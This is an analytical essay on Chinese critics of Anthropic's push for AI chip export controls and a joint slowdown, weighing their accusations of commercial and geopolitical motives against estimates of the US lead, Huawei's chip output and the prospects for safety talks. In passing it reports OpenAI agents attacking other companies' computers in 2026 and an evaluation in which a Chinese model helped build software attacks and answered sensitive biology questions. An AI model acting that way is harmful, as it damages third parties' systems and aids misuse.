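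The Foreign Ministry was milder. On 14 September, ten days before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He wanted all parties to work together and, in his reported remarks, did not discuss Amodei's motives.

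Hu Xijin (胡锡进, 2026), a former editor of *Global Times* and one of China's best-known commentators, made a more careful accusation in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*. He believed Amodei did want to reduce the danger. Hu knows several people who run AI agents on a separate computer so that the software cannot get at their bank passwords. But he thought Amodei wanted to slow the riskiest work and hold back Chinese AI at the same time, and he called the second aim open and strong. In Hu's view, Amodei has no means of holding China back himself, so he needs the US government to do it.

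A pretext is a reason given to hide the real one, whereas Hu describes Amodei as having two aims and admitting to both. If Amodei has both aims, China has the same reason to resist the controls as it would if safety were only a pretext, but it should also take his warnings about the danger seriously.

### More restraint for China than for America

*Global Times* drew attention to the order of Amodei's proposals. In its summary, he would first choke off China's supplies (卡脖子) to widen the gap, then negotiate conditionally with China about slowing down together. China would lose access to chips at once, without agreeing to anything.

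This leaves out what Amodei asked of American companies. In the same essay, he wanted them to let in outside evaluators and coordinate their pace before any agreement with China. In June he had also proposed legal limits, which would apply to Anthropic's own models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), an analysis by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, reports that he wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a training threshold and the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks.

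Anthropic also proposed in June that leading developers slow down or pause together, because it thought AI systems might be able to design and train their successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says the pause would put laboratories in different countries under the same conditions and would work only if both the United States and China took part.

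Anthropic also asks for restraint from Americans, but Washington is much less likely to impose that than to tighten chip controls. The US government already controls chips and can change the rules quickly, whereas limits on American developers need a new law or an agreement among competitors. Within two days of Amodei's essay, President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". If his administration had adopted only the parts of the plan it liked, China would have lost chips while American companies continued as before. A Chinese reader can reasonably judge the plan by that likely outcome, whatever Amodei hoped for.

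Anthropic's conduct gives critics some further support. It released its model Fable 5 five days after proposing the pause, and Fudan University found only a vague willingness to join one. The release did not contradict the proposal, because Anthropic had said that a pause by a single developer would achieve much less, since rivals would overtake it. But a promise to stop when everyone else stops requires nothing of Anthropic until they do. Its decision in September to let in outside evaluators immediately, without waiting for rivals, is better evidence of sincerity.

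Yao and Guo point out another asymmetry. Amodei proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, which would leave the United States free to use them abroad. They argue that if he were concerned with the safety of humanity, the limit should apply everywhere. The objection is fair if the worry is that the weapons might malfunction. However, Amodei made the proposal while discussing civil liberties, where the worry is that a government might turn such weapons on its own citizens. The proposal suggests that he trusts the American armed forces more than a Chinese reader would, but it is weak evidence about whether he fears losing control of AI.

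### A lead to use or a lead to keep

Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, thinks Amodei contradicts himself. Xiang said in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) that Amodei admits a worldwide slowdown will need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead. The newspaper quoted Amodei's prediction that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

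There is no contradiction if American developers use the lead to slow down, or if it gives Washington a stronger position in talks. But Amodei said he chose those years because AI would matter most geopolitically then. In written testimony to the Senate in 2025, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra likewise said the Biden administration did too little to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". Nor did Anthropic ask American developers to give up any of the lead in its May 2026 paper. On this evidence, Anthropic would want America to stay ahead even if alignment turned out to be easy.

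The criticism applies less to the September essay, because Amodei proposed in it that democracies slow down by up to the size of their lead. He would answer more of the criticism by saying how much developers should slow down within that limit and when the controls should end.

Chinese commentators also cite what other Americans say. The Global Times editorial *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (July 2026) attributed the chip controls to a belief that advanced AI gives whoever controls it overwhelming military and economic advantages, and that the United States must therefore lead at all costs. Hu Xijin wrote in a column the day after Amodei's essay that Washington was blocking chips to keep American AI a generation ahead, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that America would have no tomorrow if China won the race.

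These are good examples of how American politicians think about China, but they are less useful as evidence about Amodei, who disagrees with them about the danger. Trump wanted to stay ahead and saw no need to slow down, while Amodei wanted a lead partly so that American companies could slow down.

### Cheaper Chinese competitors

Many Chinese critics say the motive is commercial. Six days after Anthropic published its May paper, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026). Tang and Hu wrote that the paper was "essentially aimed at safeguarding its own commercial interests".

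At the end of May the newspaper published another, longer article on the subject, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026). It says Anthropic wanted to make itself look better by attributing Chinese progress to American chips and distillation, to weaken its rivals with the government's help, and to get Washington to promote its products abroad. Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000.

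Science and Technology Daily supported the charge with a price comparison by Morph, an American company that tests AI models. Producing 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with comparable OpenAI models, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. The newspaper advised Anthropic to cut its prices.

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who had warned about "tools of exclusion", told Global Times that open Chinese models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and appeal to developers around the world. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in chip controls, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to train their next models or serve customers online.

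Commercial interest alone doesn't explain Amodei's campaign, though. Hu Xijin remarked that even Sam Altman of OpenAI had not publicly attacked Chinese open models as Amodei had. OpenAI competes with the same models and would gain from the same controls, so Amodei's beliefs about AI and authoritarian governments better explain why he campaigns harder.

Anthropic has also given up revenue. In 2025 it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, and in early 2026 it refused the US Defense Department's request to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Fudan University treats the dispute as part of Anthropic's effort to build a reputation for responsibility. That may be partly right, but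 if both profitable and costly decisions count as evidence of a commercial motive, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, explained to Global Times how fear might be profitable. If people believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, he said, they come to see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. This increases its political importance, raises barriers to competitors and boosts its valuation. Altman similarly accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he later endorsed the September essay.

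Frightening officials can also hurt a company, as Anthropic found when the June order made it switch off Fable 5. Anthropic's response is better evidence for its critics. Fudan University said the company was protecting its reputation shortly before a possible stock market listing by playing down the flaw in the model's safeguards. Anthropic may have been right about the flaw, but it invites suspicion by warning the world about AI while reassuring customers about its own product.

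Yao and Guo also argue that compulsory testing would favour Anthropic, which already pays for extensive tests, while start-ups, universities and open-source projects would face a new expense. This seems exaggerated, because Amodei's rule would apply only above a training threshold, and few universities or small companies could afford to train a model that large. The rule could matter a good deal to large developers of open-weight models. If tests found a serious danger, the government might block the release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

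The two scholars accept that safety and commercial interests "can reinforce each other". A company that makes smoke alarms gains from fire regulations, but its gain is not evidence about how often houses burn down. Anthropic's interests matter most where outsiders have to take its word, for example about what an unreleased model can do, and less for claims that others can check, such as whether Chinese developers lack chips.

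### Summits and a stock market listing

The timing of Anthropic's proposals added to the suspicion. *Science and Technology Daily* called the May paper "inexplicably ill-timed". The paper appeared on 14 May, during Trump's visit to China, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed during the visit to hold government talks on AI, according to a June report from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Liang and Hu complained that Anthropic had asked for tougher measures when it could have argued for dialogue.

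Amodei published his September essay 12 days before the next planned meeting between Trump and Xi. Officials from the two countries were also due to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI that month, according to sources cited by The Straits Times.

Fudan University's analysis of the pause proposal observed that the figures Anthropic used to show how close the danger was also advertise the company's abilities to investors. Anthropic had reported, for example, that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code recently added to its software. It proposed the pause three days after filing confidentially for a listing on 1 June, and it had filed a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. In August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the account linked to the state broadcaster, set Anthropic's belief that it was saving humanity beside reports that it would tell investors its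 potential market exceeded $30 trillion.

The dates are weak evidence of a pretext, because a sincere advocate might well have chosen the same ones. Sincere advocates also publish when politicians are paying attention, and Congress was debating export controls in May. Amodei had another reason to write in September. Hu Xijin reported that Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition after the Hugging Face incident became public in late July. Almost any date would have looked suspicious in a year with several presidential meetings and a planned listing.

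Anthropic's record also counts against this argument. Amodei called publicly for chip controls in January 2025, and the company did so again that April, more than a year before it filed for a listing. The date of the May paper, however, suggests that Anthropic did not consider talks with China the best hope for safety. If it had, it would probably have waited until Trump had left Beijing.

### Who should have the strongest AI?

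Some Chinese AI developers also distrust Anthropic because they do not want one company to control the most advanced AI. Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote about this on a personal blog on 13 September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match or surpass that work within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), a ChinaTalk article, translates much of the post.

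Liu imagines two extreme futures. In one, AI greatly improves everyone's standard of living. In the other, a few companies control most resources, and only a small minority can use the best technology. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second, and wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. Liu writes that if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI permanently, it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, but admits that this is a dramatic way to put it.

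The post attracted more than 100,000 views in two days. Liu then wrote that it was only a personal opinion and not meant as an attack on Anthropic, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Zhang found that online comments overwhelmingly supported the original post and some dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism.

Liu's argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere, because a company that sincerely fears AI could still end up with too much power over it. But Liu's remedy of giving everyone the strongest AI would also give it to criminals.

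Liu also reasons about competition much as Amodei does. Liu wrote that deliberately delaying DeepSeek's models would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, leaving no choice but to join the arms race. Amodei gives the same reason for not slowing down alone.

Zhang thinks many Chinese analysts underestimate how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs. These analysts study company accounts and opinion polls and look for a coordinated plan against China. Zhang once told a Chinese acquaintance in the AI field that Amodei supports export controls because he prefers democracy and thinks AI will bring enormous power. The acquaintance could hardly believe those were his only reasons. One conversation and a set of online comments can't show what most Chinese analysts think, but Zhang's account fits the published criticism, much of which explains Amodei's position by looking for what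 Anthropic gains from it.

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist at George Washington University, makes almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is too sure of itself. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares the company's views on China to religious dogma. He notes that Amodei wrote in January 2025 of AI smarter than almost all humans arriving in 2026 or 2027, and that by May 2026 the decisive date had become 2028. Ding also thinks Anthropic uses the sense of emergency for its own purposes. But if he is right about the dogma, the company means what it says, and its critics would do better to show that it is wrong than to expose a hidden motive.

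### How American industry has used the race with China

Research on American lobbying gives Chinese critics better grounds to distrust AI companies in general. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on how technology companies have used the race with China to get what they want from government.

Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in a submission asking the Trump administration for faster construction of data centres and fewer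 copyright restrictions. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

In these cases, companies used fear of China to argue for money or against regulation. Anthropic's Chinese critics instead accuse it of using fear of AI to argue for measures against China. The research shows that American companies invoke the national interest when it suits them. It does not show that safety is a pretext for containing China, and several of the companies it describes wanted fewer safety rules.

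Commercial interests have also worked against chip controls. Nvidia called the controls misguided, and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed strengthening them. Yao and Guo also offer a political explanation, suggesting that Amodei's language about democratic leadership was meant to repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. His call for tighter chip controls in June weakens this explanation, because the administration had been licensing sales of the H200 to China for months and he was criticising its policy.

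People who do not sell AI make the same case. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz support the controls. Researchers at CSET and the think tank RAND also influenced the policy, according to Transformer. Both organisations received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, which is also Transformer's main funder, has close links with Anthropic, and its former chief executive joined the company in 2025. These researchers are therefore not entirely independent of Anthropic, but they do not earn more when a Chinese developer loses customers.

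Some supporters of the controls held their views before Anthropic had much to sell. Transformer cites a *Wired* report that traces the 2022 controls to a few people who had worked at CSET and in the White House. They included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the controls in government before defending them for Anthropic.

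## Does denying compute buy time for alignment?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI developers, whose best models were roughly four to nine months behind American ones in 2026. It is much less clear that they have bought time for alignment, because outsiders can see little evidence that American companies have used their lead for that purpose. Chinese critics, and some Western ones, argue that a shortage of chips makes China more self-reliant and efficient, and that the United States uses the time only to race.

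### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese media can cite figures that make the controls look almost useless. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported 2.7 percent in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

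These percentages compare test scores, and two models that answer nearly everything correctly can have similar scores but differ widely in ability. In the summer, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 91.4 percent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored 90.9 percent. On CAISI's own private test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The private test is probably the better guide to ability, because developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen.

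Researchers often prefer to measure the gap in months, by asking how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. They combine results from many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Epoch AI has done this for models since 2023. CAISI (2026) did it for DeepSeek V4 Pro before testing GLM-5.2, and the blogger scaling01 did it for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

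| Estimate | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Leading models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, about 4 in cyber skills |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

All these figures measure past lags, but the buying-time argument depends on how long China will need to reach America's current level. That can take longer than it did in the past if the leader has recently sped up. Scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to need nearly nine months (with a range of about 6.6 to 12.5) to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. On the blogger's trend lines, Chinese models do not catch up at all. These forecasts extrapolate from a few data points, but they are more relevant to the buying-time argument than past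 lags are.

Estimates from the second half of 2026 don't settle whether the gap is closing. The British and American testing bodies' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and linked it to the controls and a crackdown on distillation.

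### How many AI chips can China make?

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia would sell about 5.9 million, most of them far more powerful. Converted into H100s by their total processing performance (TPP), the two companies' output compares as follows:

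880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 percent

Even at the edge of Epoch's range of uncertainty, Huawei would reach only 6 percent.

Somala worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would support. Half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory, because Huawei doesn't have enough of the high-bandwidth kind. Another 510,000 or so use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Somala expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, and thinks its output could then stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China made in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

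The comparison leaves out software, where Nvidia is ahead, and Huawei's skill at linking many weaker chips. It also covers only two companies, and Chinese developers use many chips that Huawei did not make. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. More than half of China's would be models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The projection is probably too high for China, because it assumed H20 deliveries that Washington and then Beijing interrupted. Smuggling adds to China's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported trade data consistent with over $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

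Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, puts the overall American advantage at about tenfold. That is much smaller than Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, and it is the better figure for estimating how many months or years ahead the United States is.

### Have the controls made China self-reliant?

Chinese commentators say American pressure created the industry it was meant to stop. In *Targeting China's advanced chips is another step in the wrong direction*, a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, Mei wrote that the controls had "spurred China's domestic chip ecosystem" and pointed out that China's chip exports doubled between 2018 and 2024. In the *Global Times* article *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, Ma (2026) reported that Huawei would have its Ascend 960DT ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

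Huawei's sales are better evidence here than export figures, which include every kind of chip, even those in washing machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026), the company earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and already had large orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These companies had long preferred Nvidia. The controls, together with Beijing's pressure not to buy American, gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to compete for.

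But Huawei can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumes that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026, well above Epoch's figure for that year, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's computing power would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, a figure Anthropic also cited, because Nvidia is both improving its chips and expanding production.

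Supporters of the controls add that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, cites a national investment fund that dates from 2014 and the Made in China 2025 plan of the following year. This history shows that the controls didn't create the ambition, but they could still have intensified the effort. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that they had prompted an "accelerated, whole-of-nation effort" to build a supply chain that could withstand them.

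China's progress in making its own chips depends heavily on lithography machines. Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred the Dutch company ASML from selling China extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC therefore still makes Huawei's processors on older deep ultraviolet machines, as it did for Huawei's 2023 phone. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC. As few as 20 percent of SMIC's 5 nm chips may work.

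China could buy many of the older machines legally. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 suitable machines in 2024 alone, enough to make far more processors than Huawei needed for its AI chips in 2025. They want the United States and its allies to restrict sales of machines by capability, whoever the buyer is, and to stop ASML from servicing the machines already in China, which need maintenance about every six months.

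Fedasiuk and Torres fear that Huawei will soon make near-leading chips in huge quantities, while Somala expects a lack of memory to hold it back for several years. Somala thinks the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more from about 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips.

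The Chinese argument about self-reliance is therefore strongest against a policy of withholding only chips. That policy would give Huawei more customers and leave it free to expand. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for those customers, so they may do more for the American lead than the chip rules that get most of the attention.

### Is a shortage of chips what holds Chinese developers back?

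Chinese developers often say that chip controls are holding them back. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported in January that senior figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) thought China had little chance of catching up soon, and cited the controls. One analyst suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy from Nvidia. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* recounts that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July because it had run out of computing power. It is harder to see what Moonshot had to gain from this, but the episode is better evidence of trouble serving customers than of trouble training models.

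Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, are also short of money. In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan attributes these developers' lack of computing power to both the controls and limited capital. Even if Washington lifted every restriction, a company like Moonshot still could not buy as many chips as OpenAI. So the controls explain some of the gap, but nobody can say exactly how much.

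### What better methods do to a lead

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are no longer the choke point they once were, because developers can now improve AI through more efficient methods. Its main example is DeepSeek, whose cheap models of 2024 and early 2025 surprised many Americans. Those models are now outdated, and when CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model in April 2026, it was about eight months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better, but it is also much bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot may well have used clever methods, but it also needed a great deal of computing power.

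Efficiency still matters, and it is easy to add to the simple model of a lead. Suppose the follower can use published methods to reach the leader's present level with e times less compute than the leader needed. (Here e is an efficiency factor, not the mathematical constant.) It then has to make up a ratio of R/e instead of R:

g^T = R/e, so T = ln(R/e) / ln g

With R = 10, e = 3 and g = 4.5, the lead falls from about 18 months to about 10 (ln 3.33 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.20 / 1.50, or about 0.8 years). The table shows the effect at other growth rates. The lowest rate comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which found that the computing power behind AI models had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

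| Efficiency factor e, with R = 10 | Lead if g = 3.3 | Lead if g = 4.5 | Lead if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no saving) | 23 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |

If a follower can match a leader's results with 1/e of the compute, and training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the leader's lead shrinks by ln e / ln g years, however long it was. With e = 3 and g = 4.5, that is about 9 months. A leader with ten times the follower's compute would still have a useful lead, but one with three times the compute would have none.

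Scaling01's forward-looking estimate of nearly nine months fits R = 10 and g = 4.5 if e is a little over 3. That value of e would have to account for distillation, published methods and China's ability to concentrate its chips. CSIS argued that the deciding factor is whether one Chinese developer can gather enough chips, and that China could match the largest American training runs for now. It expected matching them to become impossible by about 2030, when a single run might need millions of chips.

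Published methods shorten America's lead, but they don't reduce the time the controls add, because Chinese developers could read the same papers with or without controls. Suppose America would have 5 times China's compute without controls and has 10 times with them. The controls then add ln 2 / ln 4.5 years, or about 5.5 months. If published methods cut the compute Chinese developers need by a factor e of 3, the lead is about 4.1 months without controls and 9.6 months with them, and the difference is still about 5.5 months.

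Many Chinese commentators say the shortage itself leads to better methods, which would change the calculation. In this example, the controls would buy no time if they made Chinese developers twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Scarcity probably has led to some efficiency gains, but DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too, with far more chips. Scaling01 also thinks Chinese models still need more computation than American ones to reason their way to an answer.

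Open-weight models also shorten the useful part of a lead. Epoch AI found that the best of them had been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, and CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro imply a longer delay. On either estimate, within a year of an American company developing a model with a dangerous ability, anyone can download a similar one and remove its safeguards. A lead over China therefore leaves little time for alignment work that depends on nobody else having the technology.

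### What have American developers done with their lead?

Chinese critics say the United States uses its lead to race. Much of the evidence supports them, although American companies have sometimes held models back.

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company launched it in April through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding software flaws, and released a model of similar ability, Fable 5, to the public only in June. The blogger Scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller version of Mythos with extra safety training. Scaling01 also believes that in July both OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because of the models' cyber abilities, their possible use in making weapons of mass destruction, and legal uncertainty. American companies also test their models more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which Scaling01 guesses might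 account for about another month of the gap.

Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos by a substantial three and a half months, but its employees could use the model throughout, including to help build its successors. Anthropic also waited more because of hackers and the law than because of alignment. Nothing suggests that it waited because it was comfortably ahead of China, though a company with a Chinese rival a week behind might have waited less.

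It is hard to find a case in which an American developer delayed training a model, or moved computing power to alignment research, because it had a lead over China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was still proposing limits on the pace of progress in November 2026, so companies had probably not adopted them by then.

One likely reason is competition among US companies, which chip controls do not affect. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Sol a month after Anthropic's Fable 5, and scaling01's trend lines for the two companies on one popular index are nearly identical. If Anthropic had paused for five months, the length of its lead over Moonshot, OpenAI would have overtaken it in the first few weeks.

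So far, the controls have given American companies an opportunity that they have mostly not taken. This weakens the claim that the controls have already made AI safer. It is less of a reason to drop them, because a government that later decided to impose a slowdown would find it much easier with a nine-month lead than with none.

### Jeffrey Ding on Anthropic's evidence

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether a large lead is worth having. In ChinAI, he lists seven assumptions in Anthropic's May 2026 paper that he considers unfounded, several of them about the evidence for urgency.

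Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy a new military AI ability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that Anthropic's source was a discussion of how fast armies develop weapons in the Ukraine war, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. His research on electricity found that armies took decades to benefit from it, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses, for example, have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

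Like Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, Ding thinks the case for the controls depends on timing. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, he gives more weight to the risk that the controls push China to build supply chains that future controls can't restrict.

This is a good argument against the claim that whoever leads in 2028 will dominate the world. It is less convincing about alignment, because an AI system can do damage long before armies and businesses have learned to use it well. The OpenAI agents that attacked other companies' computers in the summer of 2026 could do so without being adopted across the economy. Ding mentions that AI may speed up its own development, but responds mainly with the example of a three-engineer team at OpenAI that let AI write all its code and spent Fridays cleaning up the results. AI has since taken over much more of the work of building its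 successors, so the example is weaker evidence than it was in May.

Ding also doubts Anthropic's claim that close competition makes developers less careful. He cites a theoretical study by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to a race sometimes makes it safer and sometimes more dangerous. The study doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, which is about how close the competitors are rather than how many there are. But Anthropic offered little evidence that a long lead makes companies more careful, and the companies' conduct in 2026 adds only a little. Ding accepts that the benefits of tighter controls might outweigh the drawbacks, and mainly wants Anthropic to admit that there are drawbacks.

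### Does denial make China race harder?

Charles Sun argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) that the controls strengthen the system they are supposed to weaken. In his account, American controls make foreign chips scarce, so Chinese companies depend more on domestic computing power, which the state subsidises. One development zone in Beijing refunds companies 40 percent of their computing costs if they use Chinese chips and 30 percent if they do not. Companies that rely on such support, he argues, have more reason to pursue the government's goals, and they acquire AI abilities in any way they can, including distillation. Washington then tightens the controls, which restarts the cycle.

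The subsidies are real, and Chan's testimony supports the idea that the controls increased the national effort. But China adopted a national plan for AI in 2017, five years before the first chip rule. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek gave competition as the reason for not slowing down. Amodei gave the same reason, though nobody has denied his company chips.

China may also try harder under the controls and still progress more slowly. Sun accepts that the controls have raised Chinese costs and preserved part of the American lead, and says the cycle lasts only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models. If Somala is right about memory, it will become harder for Chinese chips to meet that standard for several years.

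Sun's argument has an implication for safety that Sun does not discuss. When companies depend on the state for computing power, the state can more easily stop them as well as push them forward. If Beijing decided that AI was becoming too dangerous, it could slow Chinese developers by withdrawing their subsidised chips, while Washington might need a new law to slow American ones.

### Computing power for Chinese safety research

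A shortage of chips could also hurt Chinese alignment research. A company that has to turn away paying customers will probably not set aside many chips for research that earns nothing. If a Chinese developer still built a very powerful model, it would understand the model less well, and the rest of the world would share the danger.

There is little direct evidence that the chip shortage has reduced Chinese developers' safety work. They publish fewer safety results than American developers, but they might do so even with plenty of chips. Z.ai, at least, seems to have improved its safeguards during the shortage. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests and probably resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. But it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it never refused to develop working software attacks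 when the request had no openly malicious purpose. These results concern misuse and provide little evidence about research on keeping a model under control.

Many alignment experiments need far less computing power than training a leading model. Researchers in China can download the weights of strong Chinese models and study them on a modest number of chips. Under the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies can also still rent limited computing power abroad. The shortage would most hinder work on the largest models, where alignment researchers expect the most serious problems. Washington could license extra chips for that work, but a laboratory could use them to train a more powerful model, and American officials would struggle to check how they were used.

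## Do chip controls help or hurt talks with China on AI safety?

The United States and China have talked about AI safety despite the chip controls, but the controls have not led China to accept any limit on its AI development. Some supporters see the controls as leverage, because China might agree to a joint slowdown only if it expected to lose a race. Some opponents think the controls destroy the trust an agreement would need, making any safety proposal from Washington look like another restriction. The official talks are a weak test of either view, because neither government has publicly proposed a joint slowdown, and Taiwan, trade and alarm about the newest models have also affected when the two sides talk.

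### Leverage and trust

Supporters of the controls argue that they give the United States leverage in talks. A country that expects to win a race, or at least to draw level, has little reason to call it off. If China is short of chips and expects to fall further behind, it may prefer a limit on both countries. Supporters compare the controls to weapons, which a government gives up as part of an arms control treaty and not before negotiations start. They add that the controls have already harmed relations with China, which has resented them since 2022 and would not forget them if Washington lifted them now. Chatham House doubts that the controls are the best bargaining chip, because on their own they will not keep China from developing advanced AI.

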